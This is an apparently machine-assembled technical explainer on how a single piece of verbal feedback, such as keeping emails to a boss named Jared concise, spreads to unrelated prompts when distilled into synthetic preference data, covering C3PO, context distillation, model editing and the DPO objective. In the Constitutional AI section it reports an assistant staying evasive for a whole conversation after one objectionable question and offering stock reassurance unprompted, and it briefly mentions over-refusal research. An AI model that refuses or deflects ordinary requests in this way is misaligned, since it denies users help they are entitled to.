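# Overgeneralization when one piece of verbal feedback is turned into synthetic preference data

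## From one sentence of feedback to a changed model

Verbal feedback is a short statement, in ordinary language, of how a language model's behavior should change. A user who finds the model's drafts too long might write, "Be more concise when emailing my boss Jared." Typing that sentence takes seconds, while rating answers or writing corrected ones takes hours. Some methods therefore use language models to expand the sentence into training data for the user's model. The trained model may write shorter emails to Jared, as the user wanted, but also shorter emails to everyone else and shorter essays and explanations. Applying feedback to prompts where it does not belong is called overgeneralization, or spillover.

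The scope of a piece of feedback is the set of prompts to which the user wants it to apply. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, gave the Jared sentence to OpenAI's GPT-4 as a sample when they asked it to write more feedback of the same kind. They also sorted prompts by how they relate to a scope. Three invented prompts show the sorting for Jared:

- In-scope, where the feedback applies: "Write an email to my boss Jared asking to move Thursday's budget review to Friday."
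- Near-scope, where the prompt looks similar but the feedback does not apply: "Write an email to my landlord asking him to repair the heating."
- Out-of-scope, where the prompt has nothing to do with the feedback: "Why is the sky blue?"

Near-scope prompts are the hard ones. The landlord email shares its format and most of its wording with the Jared email, so they can be told apart only by the recipient. The feedback also leaves some cases unclear, such as a text message to Jared or an email to the whole team with Jared copied, where a person would guess or ask.

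### Keeping the sentence in the prompt

The simplest way to make a model follow the sentence is to store it and place it ahead of every later request. The model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) don't change, and the user can delete the sentence later. However, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that a standing prompt uses compute and memory on every request and takes up room in the context window, the limited stretch of text a model can process at once. Their prompt contained 4,600 words of sample conversations. One line about Jared adds very little, but users rarely stop at one correction. As Stephan and colleagues observed, when feedback accumulates, each request takes more compute and it becomes harder to tell which pieces of feedback apply.

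Long lists of instructions are hard for models to follow in full, even when every instruction applies. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), models followed individual instructions at a fairly steady rate as the list grew, but the share of answers that satisfied the whole list kept falling. Arithmetic explains much of this decline. A model that follows each instruction 95% of the time, independently, follows all of a ten-item list only about 60% of the time. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) treats the decline as a robust finding that several groups have replicated. Repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt may partly fix the problem. In *Instruction Capacity* (2026), this brought compliance back to 90–100% in many cases.

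These figures are only a rough guide to stored feedback. When a user has forty saved corrections, most are irrelevant to any given request, so the model has to pick out the few that apply and follow only those.

### Moving the sentence into the weights

The alternative is to train the model until it behaves as wanted without being shown the feedback. The model before this training is called the base model. The simplest training method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which adjusts the weights to make a given set of responses more probable. For Jared, those responses would be short emails.

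Context distillation gets those short emails from the model itself. With the instruction in its prompt, the model already writes roughly what the user wants, and training then teaches it to answer that way without the instruction. Askell and colleagues introduced the technique and distinguished it from fine-tuning on the text of the prompt, which teaches the model to produce text like the prompt rather than to behave as if the prompt were there. For example, a model prompted with the numbers from 1 to 63 will predict 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list will not open with 64, though it will pick up the counting pattern once a sequence is under way.

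Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, made this a general method. A "teacher" copy of the model answers using detailed instructions, and a "student" copy learns to give the same answers from a shorter prompt. On ten language tasks, the score of a student given no instructions rose from 9.0 to 34.7 on a measure of overlap with reference answers. The teacher scored 43.4 but used about eleven times as many tokens (the word fragments models process) per query. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) later replaced the fixed training texts of earlier versions with the student's own output and applied the method to system prompts, the standing instructions a developer writes for a model.

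A third route expands the sentence into preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. For the budget-review prompt, the chosen response might be a three-line email, and the rejected one might be the four paragraphs that the base model wrote by default. When models rather than people produce the prompts, responses and labels, the result is synthetic preference data. Unlike an SFT example, a preference pair also shows the model what to stop doing.

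The usual way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced. DPO trains the model to favor the chosen response over the rejected one more strongly than a frozen reference model does. Here, the reference is the base model. Older procedures first trained a separate reward model to score responses, then used reinforcement learning to increase those scores. DPO needs neither step. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that using the reference model also penalizes the trained model for drifting too far from its starting point.

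Training removes the recurring overhead but can change unrelated answers, because the same weights produce all of them. A dataset made only of emails to Jared contains no information about the landlord, but training on it can still change answers involving the landlord. The original DPO paper left open how well a DPO-trained model generalizes beyond its training distribution.

An experiment by Snell and colleagues shows how easily a model learns the wrong condition for a behavior. They trained a student to perform one of four classification tasks according to a number in its prompt, then shuffled the numbers and trained it again. In one version, each number appeared only with inputs from its own task, so the student could ignore the number and rely on the input alone. It largely did so: with the wrong number in the prompt, it still scored 61% on the task that usually went with that input.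 In the other version, every number appeared with inputs from all four tasks, and this score was only 16%. Accuracy with the right number was similar in the two versions, at 68% and 70%, so a developer who tested only with the right numbers would have seen no problem. Similarly, if every training prompt asks for an email to Jared, the fact that the prompt asks for an email, or even that it makes a request, predicts a short answer as well as his name does.

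Snell and colleagues also distilled single changed facts into a student model. Its score rose from 34 to 79 on reworded questions about the changed fact, but fell from 80 to 48 on neighboring facts that should have stayed the same. Most of the drop was already present in the teacher, which had the changed fact in its prompt and scored only 58 on the neighboring facts, despite instructions to leave unrelated facts alone. GPT-3, a larger model, scored 75 with the same prompt, so they expected better teachers to fix most of the problem. A better teacher could plausibly reduce the errors the student copies, but it would help less with the further ten-point drop between teacher and student.

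### From rules for every prompt to feedback for some

Scope got little attention at first because there was little need to limit where a rule applied. Askell and colleagues distilled a prompt meant to make an assistant helpful, honest and harmless. People want those traits in every conversation, so it is desirable for them to spread to new prompts.

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) added the other half of the later method by having a model turn written principles into training data. Their model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticized its answers in light of a principle, and rewrote them. They used the rewritten answers for SFT, then had a model compare pairs of responses and pick the less harmful one according to one of 16 rotating principles. The resulting 182,831 machine-labeled comparisons went into training a preference model, whose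 scores guided reinforcement learning.

Even rules meant for every prompt turned out to have something like a scope. Bai and colleagues noted that, after one objectionable question, their earlier assistant could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. Human raters had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. The new method had a milder version of this problem, in which over-trained models could answer most of the provocative prompts with stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", whether or not the person needed comfort. The team also mixed ordinary helpful answers into the fine-tuning data to keep the model useful. Later methods similarly add examples of behavior to preserve.

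Researchers in model editing, who try to correct one fact or behavior in a trained model without changing the rest, had to deal with scope much earlier. An edit that changes the name of the British prime minister should change the answer to "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" but not the answer to who the French president is. In *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) defined an edit's scope as the set of inputs whose correct answer the edit changes. They called inputs that resemble the edit but fall outside its scope "hard out-of-scope", which correspond to the near-scope prompts in the Jared example. They also conceded that the correct scope may be unknown or ambiguous. Some of their edits were already close to verbal feedback, such as one that instructed a chat model to take a negative view of bananas.

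Their system, SERAC, doesn't change the base model. It stores each edit in a memory, and a small classifier decides whether a new input falls under any of them. If one applies, a second model answers using that edit; otherwise the base model answers. *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (2022) made the condition explicit. Users write corrections in the form "If (condition), then (consequence)", which the Jared sentence fits easily, and a separate component estimates whether the condition holds.

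Even with a separate gate, it is still difficult to decide which inputs the feedback applies to. On a fact-checking task, SERAC's classifier was right on 99% of easy out-of-scope inputs but only 71% of hard ones. The memory can also grow without limit. Mitchell and colleagues suggested periodically emptying it by distilling its contents into the base model, but that would put the scope problem back into the weights. It is also hard to tell whether a gate works. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) found no case in its tests where leaving a query to the unedited model was the only winning choice, so the tests could not show the benefit of a good gate.

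Stephan and colleagues brought these two lines of work together to handle verbal feedback that applies only in some situations. They noted that context distillation and Constitutional AI had mostly been used to teach models universal rules, while model editing had mostly dealt with facts. Their method, C3PO (Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization), runs DPO on preference pairs for prompts where the feedback applies and adds training terms that preserve the base model's behavior elsewhere.

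*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), classifies uses of language feedback by when the feedback acts. Feedback can define the task in advance, guide a single answer while the model is working on it, or change the weights through training. Preference pairs are used in training, so they affect all later interactions. The survey also ranks training methods by how much of the original wording survives, and it places preference pairs at the most compressed end because each pair reduces a judgment to "this one is better". The Jared sentence therefore loses words including "when emailing my boss Jared", and only the choice of training prompts can still convey that condition. The survey lists four field-wide challenges as the quality of the models that give feedback, the design of tools, adversarial feedback and the lack of formal guarantees.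 It doesn't list scope, which is a little surprising given how much it emphasizes the permanence of training.

### Two failures, and why curing one can worsen the other

A model told to keep emails to Jared short can fail by still writing him long ones, or by starting to write short emails to other people, such as the landlord. One score cannot capture both failures. The base model, before any training on the feedback, never overgeneralizes it but never follows it either. If a model answers everything in one line, it follows the feedback perfectly but makes its other responses too short.

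Mitchell and colleagues therefore measured the two separately. Edit success is the share of in-scope inputs that get the desired answer, and drawdown is the share of out-of-scope inputs whose answer changes. The results below come from their harder question-answering test, with ten edits applied at once.

| Method | How it applies an edit | Edit success (best is 1) | Drawdown (best is 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
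| Fine-tuning | Trains on the edit itself | 0.321 | 0.109 |
| MEND | Learned change to the weights | 0.478 | 0.255 |
| ENN | Base model trained in advance to be easy to edit | 0.509 | 0.453 |
| Retrieve and prompt | Puts the relevant edit in the base model's prompt | 0.278 | 0.027 |
| SERAC | Passes in-scope inputs to a second model | 0.913 | 0.028 |

Among the three methods that change the weights, each gain in edit success came with more damage elsewhere. Stronger training makes larger changes to weights that the landlord email also depends on, and nothing in the in-scope examples penalizes those changes. Weaker training, or a strong pull toward the base model, preserves the landlord email, but Jared still gets four paragraphs. The conflict is sharpest for near-scope prompts, because the model has to change its answer to one prompt and keep its answer to another that is almost the same.

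SERAC avoided the pattern on this test by moving the decision about scope out of the base model, so only certain methods tend to show the trade-off. For verbal feedback, the tendency is still strong. Stephan and colleagues found that with the existing methods they tried, including leaving the feedback in the prompt, the better a model followed a piece of feedback where it applied, the more its behavior changed where it did not.

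## How the synthetic prompts and preference pairs are built

C3PO tries to avoid this trade-off by training the model both on emails to Jared, which should become shorter, and on prompts like the landlord email and the question about the sky, which it should answer as before. GPT-4 writes the in-scope and near-scope prompts, and the user's own model writes all the responses. Stephan and colleagues used Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, as the user's model in their experiments.

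### From one sentence to a set of prompts

The pipeline treats feedback as an effect plus a domain. In the Jared sentence, the effect is "be more concise" and the domain is "writing an email to my boss Jared". GPT-4 writes the prompts from the domain alone, so it can't favor requests that suit short answers.

GPT-4 first proposes categories of prompts. Each should be slightly wider than the domain, so that it can include prompts where the feedback applies and prompts where it doesn't. GPT-4 then reviews its list and broadens any category that is too narrow. In a sample answer that Stephan and colleagues supply for the topic of direct messages on social media, "Communicating with strangers via DM" becomes "Communicating with strangers", because every prompt in the original category would have concerned direct messages and none could have served as a counterexample.

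GPT-4 next fills each category with in-scope and near-scope prompts. For Jared, two categories might look like this (the categories and prompts are invented):

| Category | In-scope prompt | Near-scope prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Rescheduling an appointment | Write an email to my boss Jared asking to move Thursday's budget review to Friday. | Write an email to my dentist asking to move Thursday's check-up to Friday. |
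| Asking for a repair | Write an email to my boss Jared asking him to get the office printer fixed. | Write an email to my landlord asking him to repair the heating. |

Both columns share the same categories, so only the recipient predicts which answer should change. If all the emails to Jared were about meetings and all the others were about repairs, the model could learn to write briefly about meetings. Snell and colleagues got the same benefit in their experiment by pairing every task number with every kind of input.

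For the in-scope prompts, GPT-4 has to imagine a person whose job is to edit every response that falls within the topic. Each prompt should be so clearly within the topic that this person would always have to edit the response. Near-scope prompts should never require this person to edit the response. GPT-4 also makes up any names and facts a prompt needs to stand on its own.

Near-scope prompts are harder to write because GPT-4 has to stay close to a topic without entering it. Stephan and colleagues have it work in stages. It notes what it may and may not discuss, drafts a numbered list of prompts, and then rewrites any that fall inside the topic. It does not do this revision for in-scope prompts. The instructions include an example in which the category is plane crashes and the topic to avoid is the quality of Airbus airplanes. The second draft prompt asks for a fictional news article about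 an Airbus crash caused by a quality problem, and the revision changes the airplane to a Boeing. The sixth compares the safety records of Embraer and Airbus, and the revision drops Airbus.

In the worked example, one prompt that remains after the revision breaks the rule about staying in the category. It asks which Airbus business segments operate in the satellite industry, which has nothing to do with plane crashes. The prompt is still useful, because if "Airbus" appeared only in in-scope prompts, the model could learn to apply the feedback whenever the word appeared. Jared's name raises the same problem, so a good near-scope set would include a prompt like "Write a toast for my boss Jared's birthday dinner" (also invented), which names him but doesn't ask for an email.

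Stephan and colleagues draw the out-of-scope prompts at random from the Open Instruction Generalist dataset, a public collection that mixes math, question answering and chat, instead of generating them. They use the same set for every piece of feedback. Each piece of feedback has 960 out-of-scope prompts and 960 near-scope prompts, or 30 near-scope prompts for each of the 32 categories.

Stephan and colleagues illustrate the result with feedback that asks for "only a code snippet and no explanations" in reply to specific Python coding questions:

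| Category | In-scope prompt | Near-scope prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Data structures in various languages | "Write a basic Queue class in Python." | "What good C++ libraries are there for trees?" |
| Statistical computing in different environments | "How can I implement backprop in Python?" | "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" |

One of the out-of-scope prompts is "When did the Haitian revolution begin?"

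The Julia question works well as a near-scope prompt because it mentions Python but doesn't ask for code. The C++ question is weaker because it differs from the Queue prompt in two ways, concerning another language and asking for advice instead of code. A model that answered every coding request in every language with bare code would still handle both near-scope prompts correctly. The prompt "Write a basic Queue class in C++" would reveal that mistake.

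### From prompts to preference pairs

The base model first answers every prompt without seeing the feedback. For the budget review it might write four paragraphs that wish Jared well, explain the scheduling conflict, apologize for the trouble and thank him in advance.

For in-scope prompts only, the base model then gets its own answer back with the feedback. It writes two or three sentences on what needs to change, then a revised response. The instructions require it to keep everything in the old answer that matters for answering the prompt correctly. The revision might read: "Hi Jared, could we move Thursday's budget review to Friday? Any time works for me." The revision becomes the chosen response, and the original four-paragraph answer becomes the rejected one. No person or model has to compare the two, because the order in which the model wrote them determines the label.

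For near-scope and out-of-scope prompts, the pipeline stores the base model's answer as the one to keep. The training terms that preserve behavior then make these answers more probable.

| Set | What it contains | What the model can learn | Likely error without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-scope | The budget-review prompt with a long rejected email and a short chosen one | Emails to Jared should be shorter | Jared still gets four paragraphs |
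| Near-scope | The landlord prompt with the base model's usual email | Emails to other people should stay as they are | All emails get shorter |
| Out-of-scope | The question about the sky with the base model's usual explanation | Everything else should stay as it is | Explanations and essays shrink, or change in other ways |

The out-of-scope prompts are needed as well as the near-scope ones, because near-scope prompts for Jared are nearly all requests for some kind of message and contain little information about how to solve an equation. When Stephan and colleagues tuned the training loss, they found that both sets needed a weight above zero.

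The two preservation sets contain single answers, not pairs, so they give the model examples of acceptable long emails to the landlord but no examples of short ones marked as worse. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (2026) addresses a similar gap with reverse pairs, in which a response rejected for one prompt becomes the chosen response for a prompt it fits.

### Two related ways to build pairs

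*RLCD* (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation; Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) had already labeled responses by how they were generated. When a model judges two answers to the same prompt, as in Constitutional AI, the answers are often about equally good, so its choice can be mostly noise. RLCD instead makes two versions of the prompt with opposite notes, for example one asking for a harmless response and one asking for a harmful response, and labels the answer to the harmless version as chosen. Yang and colleagues then trained a preference model on these pairs and used it for reinforcement learning.

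They advise wording the two versions of the prompt as similarly as possible, because any other difference between them can also appear in the responses. For Jared, one version might include a note to write a brief email and the other a note to write a long-winded one. Both notes would push the model away from its normal behavior, so the rejected email would probably ramble more than any the user has complained about. C3PO uses the model's normal answer as the rejected response, so its pairs stay closer to the change the user wants.

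RLCD had no prompts on which the model's behavior was supposed to stay the same, since its principles were meant for every prompt in a task. Its results also show that training for one quality can change others. When asked what Thomas Edison invented, the base model replied, "An alkaline battery." After RLCD training for helpfulness, the model wrote more than a hundred words about his inventions and their effect on the world. Yang and colleagues present this as a clear improvement, and many readers would agree, but the training phrases were about helpfulness, not length.

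Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, built pairs much as C3PO does, at about the same time. They also paired a response with its revision and trained on the two with DPO. They wanted a chatbot to avoid a subject when its system prompt forbids it. For example, a chatbot that advises on British universities might be told not to discuss American ones.

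Castricato and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate about 2,500 pairs of rival subjects, such as Nike and Adidas. A second model wrote conversations that drifted from the permitted subject to the forbidden one, then revised the last reply to return to the permitted subject. The researchers found that the model tended to leave the forbidden subject in its revision when the plan for the conversation was still in its context, so they removed the plan before the revision step. They also discarded conversations in which the forbidden subject came up too early, was missing from the original reply, or remained after the revision. The final dataset had 162,000 conversations.

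Training changed the model's behavior only when the system prompt forbade the subject. Without that instruction, their 13-billion-parameter model mentioned the subject in 34% of test conversations both before and after training. With it, the rate fell from 34% to 15%. They achieved this without a separate preservation set, though they chose a DPO setting that keeps the model fairly close to its starting point.

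This is encouraging, but C3PO has a harder problem. In the Pink Elephant data, the system prompt states the condition, and the model only has to follow it. A model trained with C3PO has to recognize from the request alone whether the user's feedback applies.

### Where the data can go wrong

A revision can change more than the user asked for. C3PO prompts the base model for an "amazing high-quality response" that improves on the old one as well as following the feedback, which encourages extra changes. The new email to Jared may be shorter but also warmer, better formatted or free of an error. DPO receives only the two texts and the label, so it can reinforce any of these differences.

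Telling the reviser to leave everything else alone doesn't fully solve the problem. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) used language models to rewrite responses so that a single quality, such as sentiment, would change. They found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos as well, whatever quality it was supposed to change. When they flipped the sentiment and then flipped it back, the reward model's scores did not return to their original values. They therefore compare a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite, so that both texts have been cleaned up in the same way.

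Reber and colleagues use this to measure what reward models respond to, but one could build preference pairs the same way. For Jared, the rejected email would be the short revision expanded again. Both emails would then have the typos corrected, so the pair wouldn't differ in that respect. However, the rejected email would no longer be the one the model writes by default. The method also assumes that rewriting has the same side effects in both directions. This is doubtful for length, because a model drops details when it shortens an email and makes some up when it lengthens one.

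D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, also wanted pairs with as few irrelevant differences as possible. They had GPT-4 Turbo make minimal revisions to answers from Llama-3-8B. On average, an answer and its revision shared about 43% of their combined tokens, only slightly more than the 39% shared by two answers Llama had written independently. But shared tokens are a crude measure, and GPT-4 Turbo had the broad task of improving clarity, correctness and engagement. The measure is even less informative for feedback about length, because a good revision deletes most of the words anyway.

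A more direct check is to score each pair on both the requested quality and overall quality. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* with two judge prompts, only one of which contains the criterion. They first keep only the prompts where responses that meet the criterion also tend to score better overall. They then compare the two responses in each pair, divide the gap in criterion scores by either that gap or the gap in overall scores, whichever is larger, and drop the pair if the result is below 0.6. If a revised email beat the original by three points on conciseness but six on overall quality, the ratio would be 0.5 and they would drop the pair.

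On IFBench, a test of instruction following, Wang and colleagues raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 25.7 to 35.0 with the full method, but only to 28.7 without these two checks. The checks seem to account for about two-thirds of the gain, although each figure comes from a single training run.

However, personal feedback would need a different filter. Wang and colleagues also require the chosen response to have higher overall quality, which makes sense for criteria like citing primary sources. But one piece of feedback in C3PO's test set asks the model to answer anything about dinosaurs "in gibberish". A judge that didn't know about this request would rate the gibberish lower, and the filter would throw out the pairs that teach what the user asked for.

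Labels can also be wrong. If the base model's first email to Jared was already short, the revised email may be no better, but C3PO still marks it as chosen. The published pipeline doesn't check whether the revision followed the feedback. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) raises the same objection to RLCD and adds a step in which the model scores both responses.

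Whether such a step helps depends on the judge. Yang and colleagues relabeled their pairs with a judge model and had GPT-4 compare assistants trained on the original and new labels. When a 7-billion-parameter model produced the data, the assistant trained on the original labels won 86% of the comparisons on harmlessness. With a 30-billion-parameter model, it won only 55%, and the assistant trained on the new labels won 64% on story outlines. Mistral-7B might have been a poor judge of its own revisions in 2024, but today's much stronger models should do better.

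Errors in the scope labels do more direct damage. Suppose the user's manager is Jared, and GPT-4 writes "Email my manager to ask for Friday off" as a near-scope prompt. C3PO would then train the model to keep writing Jared long emails. Conversely, labeling a prompt about an email to Jared's assistant as in-scope would teach the overgeneralization that the method is supposed to prevent. GPT-4's review of its drafts can catch an Airbus prompt in the wrong list, but not a mistake that depends on who Jared is.

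The out-of-scope set has a similar weakness because nobody checks it against the feedback. Another piece of feedback in the test set is that the model shouldn't answer calculus questions. The public dataset includes math, so a random sample could easily contain calculus questions, and C3PO would then train the model to keep answering them.

Finally, the prompts may cover too little of what users ask. GPT-4 writes each prompt as one to three self-contained sentences and aims for clear cases on both sides of the boundary. Unclear cases, such as a text message to Jared, are therefore unlikely to appear in either list, although guidance is most needed there. Users also paste in long threads and write "reply to this", with Jared's name only in a signature. Stephan and colleagues drew their in-scope and near-scope test prompts from the same 32 categories as their training prompts, so a model could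 do well on their test and still fail on requests like these.

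## What the training objective asks for and what it leaves open

Suppose the data are perfect, so GPT-4 has sorted every prompt correctly and each revised email to Jared differs from the original only in length. How short the model's emails to Jared become, and what happens to its emails to the landlord, then depends on the loss, which is the number that training minimizes.

### The DPO loss

For a single preference pair, the DPO loss is

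−log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) )

and training minimizes its average over all pairs. The symbols mean the following:

- x is the prompt, y⁺ the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives response y to prompt x. A model seen as a set of such probabilities is a policy.
- π₀ is the same for the frozen reference model, here the base model.
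- σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and log is the natural logarithm.
- β is a positive number that the developer picks.

Each fraction measures how far training has moved a response away from its original probability. At the start both fractions equal 1, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69, for every pair. If training makes the short email to Jared ten times as likely as before and the long one a tenth as likely, the loss for this pair at β = 1 falls to about 0.01, which leaves almost nothing to gain. At β = 0.1 the loss is still 0.49, so training keeps pushing the two probabilities further apart. A small β therefore allows a large departure from the base model.

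Stephan and colleagues print the formula without β, which is the same as setting it to 1, but they trained with β = 0.1. Their analysis shows that this difference matters.

### Which model minimizes the loss

Let π⁻ be the base model, which generates C3PO's rejected responses, and π⁺ the same model when it revises them. Because both policies are known, one can calculate DPO's target on in-scope prompts.

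Take two responses to the same prompt, y and y′, one from each policy, and ask how likely it is that y is the revision. By Bayes' rule, the probability is

π⁺(y) π⁻(y′) / ( π⁺(y) π⁻(y′) + π⁺(y′) π⁻(y) )

Dividing the top and bottom by the numerator gives σ(r(y) − r(y′)), with r(y) = log( π⁺(y) / π⁻(y) ). This is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard choice model that gives each option a score, or reward, and uses the gap between two scores to determine how often one option is chosen over the other. Here a response has a high reward if the revising model produces it more often than the base model does, regardless of its quality.

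The last step uses a result from *Direct Preference Optimization*. When preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, DPO has the same optimum as an older reinforcement-learning objective: maximize the average reward, minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ. KL(p‖q) is the average of log(p(y)/q(y)) over responses drawn from p, and it is zero only when p and q are identical. For each prompt, the best policy is proportional to π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β). Inserting the reward above, with the base model as the reference, gives

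optimal π(y) ∝ π⁻(y) · ( π⁺(y) / π⁻(y) )^(1/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to".

For example, suppose there are only two possible emails to Jared, one short and one long. The base model writes the short one 20% of the time and the revising model writes it 80% of the time. The odds of a short email are then 1 to 4 for the base model and 4 to 1 for the revising model, a 16-fold difference. At the optimum, the trained model's odds are the base model's odds times 16^(1/β).

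| β | Base odds multiplied by | Odds of short to long | Share of short emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 16 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 256 | 64 to 1 | about 98% |
| 0.1 | about 1.1 trillion | about 275 billion to 1 | almost 100% |

When β = 1, the trained model matches the revising model. When β is below 1, the objective amplifies the requested change beyond what the revising model does, even where the feedback applies. At the value used in practice, the trained model would essentially never write Jared a long email.

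One benefit of amplification is that the reviser doesn't have to be good. Even if it wrote short emails only 30% of the time, compared with the base model's 20%, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 would write them 98% of the time. Results in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) are consistent with this. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on pairs from weaker models did slightly better on average than when it was trained on its original preference data, even though the chosen responses in the original data were much better. The contrast between the two responses in a pair seems to have mattered more than the quality of either one.

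The same arithmetic applies to differences the user didn't ask for. Suppose the base model leaves out the greeting in 10% of emails and the reviser leaves it out in 15%. If we consider only this feature, the optimal model at β = 0.1 leaves it out in 92%. A user who wanted fewer paragraphs could end up sending Jared curt emails with no greeting.

### How far to trust the formula

Stephan and colleagues checked their result in a simulation with 100 possible actions and no language model. The preferred policy centered on action 70 and the other on action 40. Both were presumably bell curves, though the printed formulas lack the necessary minus sign. They drew 100 million pairs and fitted a reward to them. The fitted reward matched the formula, β = 1 recovered the preferred policy, and smaller values overshot it. For bell curves of the width they give, the formula puts the peak at 40 + 30/β.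 At β = 0.5, the peak is at action 100, the edge of the range. At β = 0.1, it would be at action 340, beyond the range, so nearly all the probability is concentrated at the edge.

The simulation confirms the algebra, but both assume that the two responses in a pair are drawn independently. C3PO's data violate this assumption because each chosen email is a revision of the email it is paired with.

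In the two-email example, independent draws produce a long chosen email and a short rejected one in 4% of pairs. Those pairs keep the optimum at 80% for β = 1. If the reviser instead leaves short emails alone and shortens three-quarters of the long ones, the overall shares are still 20% and 80%, but the short email is chosen whenever the two differ in length. The loss then keeps falling as the long email's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of β. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) makes the related point that a policy that gives the rejected response zero probability minimizes the loss even if it gives the chosen one only 10%. Real training stops well before such extremes, so the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, as well as β, limit the change.

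*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) derives the same formula for a method that pairs human answers with the model's own, assuming the network can represent the optimum. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, extend it to any reference model. They say their version does not assume Bradley-Terry, but they assume independent draws, and the derivation above shows that independent draws from two policies always fit Bradley-Terry.

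The log-odds of a judge's preferences may not be expressible as differences in reward between responses. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test. For any three responses, the log-odds that the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first must sum to zero. Pairs with one response drawn independently from each of two policies pass because the rewards cancel in this sum. A judge with circular preferences fails, and a larger network doesn't fix the mismatch. For preferences in general, *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) finds that DPO has a unique optimum but usually no explicit formula for it.

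### Why training on Jared's emails changes the landlord's

The formula gives each prompt in the preference data its own optimum. The landlord prompt has no preference pair, so the DPO loss contains no term for it.

This would be harmless in a model that stored a separate adjustable number for every combination of prompt and response, because training on Jared's emails would leave the landlord's unchanged. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, point out that the derivation of DPO assumes such a model. Real networks have far fewer weights than there are prompts and responses, so different prompts have to share them.

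A toy model with two weights shows the consequence. Weight a raises the log-odds of a short email for every recipient, and weight b raises them only for Jared. Emails to Jared therefore depend on a + b, and emails to the landlord depend on a alone. The DPO loss depends only on the sum, so any split between a and b that gives the same sum gives the same loss. Ordinary gradient descent moves both weights by the same amount. At β = 0.5, the odds of a short email to Jared have to rise 256-fold. Weight a supplies half of that increase in log-odds, which raises the odds for the landlord 16-fold. The share of emails to the landlord that are short goes from 20% to 80%, although no training example mentioned him and every label was correct.

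Gopalan and colleagues prove something similar for responses to a single prompt. Their model has three possible responses and one weight, which can raise one response only by lowering another. When most of the training pairs compare the middle response with the worst, DPO makes the best response less likely, even with unlimited error-free data. More generally, when the weights can't satisfy all the preferences, the outcome depends on which comparisons the data contains and how often each appears.

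For real networks, Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derive how one small training step on one prompt changes the answer to another:

change in log π(y | other prompt) ≈ −η · A · K · G

η is the learning rate, and A depends on the model's current predictions for the other prompt. G is the push from the training example. In DPO it has two parts, one raising the chosen response and one lowering the rejected one, and both weaken as the model separates the pair. K measures how similar the two prompts are for this network by comparing how the network's output for each responds to changes in the weights. If K is near zero, the push hardly changes the model's predictions for the other prompt.

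Ren and Sutherland illustrate this with handwritten digits. Training a network on an image of a 4 also makes it more likely to answer "4" for images of a 9, because the two look alike. The landlord email corresponds to the 9, while the question about the sky probably has a much smaller K. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the same formula to over-refusal, in which models turn down harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. To keep the calculation manageable, it tracks only the first token of each answer.

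Even on Jared's own prompts, the loss does not fully determine how the model's outputs change. Wills and colleagues stress that DPO raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, but both can still become less likely. Ren and Sutherland find that much of the lost probability goes to the output that was already most likely, especially when the rejected response was already improbable. This effect should be milder in C3PO because its rejected emails are the model's usual answers.

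### What the preservation terms add

C3PO deals with the missing prompts by adding them to the loss:

C3PO loss = DPO loss (in-scope pairs) + λ₁ · SFT loss (out-of-scope answers) + λ₂ · SFT loss (near-scope answers)

The SFT loss is the average of −log π(y|x), where y is the answer the base model gave before training. It is small when the trained model still assigns that answer a high probability. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the two preservation terms count. Stephan and colleagues used 0.2 for λ₁ and kept λ₂ no higher than 0.1.

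In the toy model, adding a preservation term for the landlord removes the ambiguity. Changing a now raises the loss, so the minimum leaves a unchanged and changes only b. For any λ₂ above zero, Jared then gets short emails 98% of the time and the landlord 20%. This suggests that the trade-off between following feedback and limiting its scope isn't inherent in the objective. It arises when a network can't easily tell the prompts apart, when labels are wrong, or when training ends before the weights converge. The size of λ₂ did matter in the C3PO experiments, so at least one of these conditions probably held.

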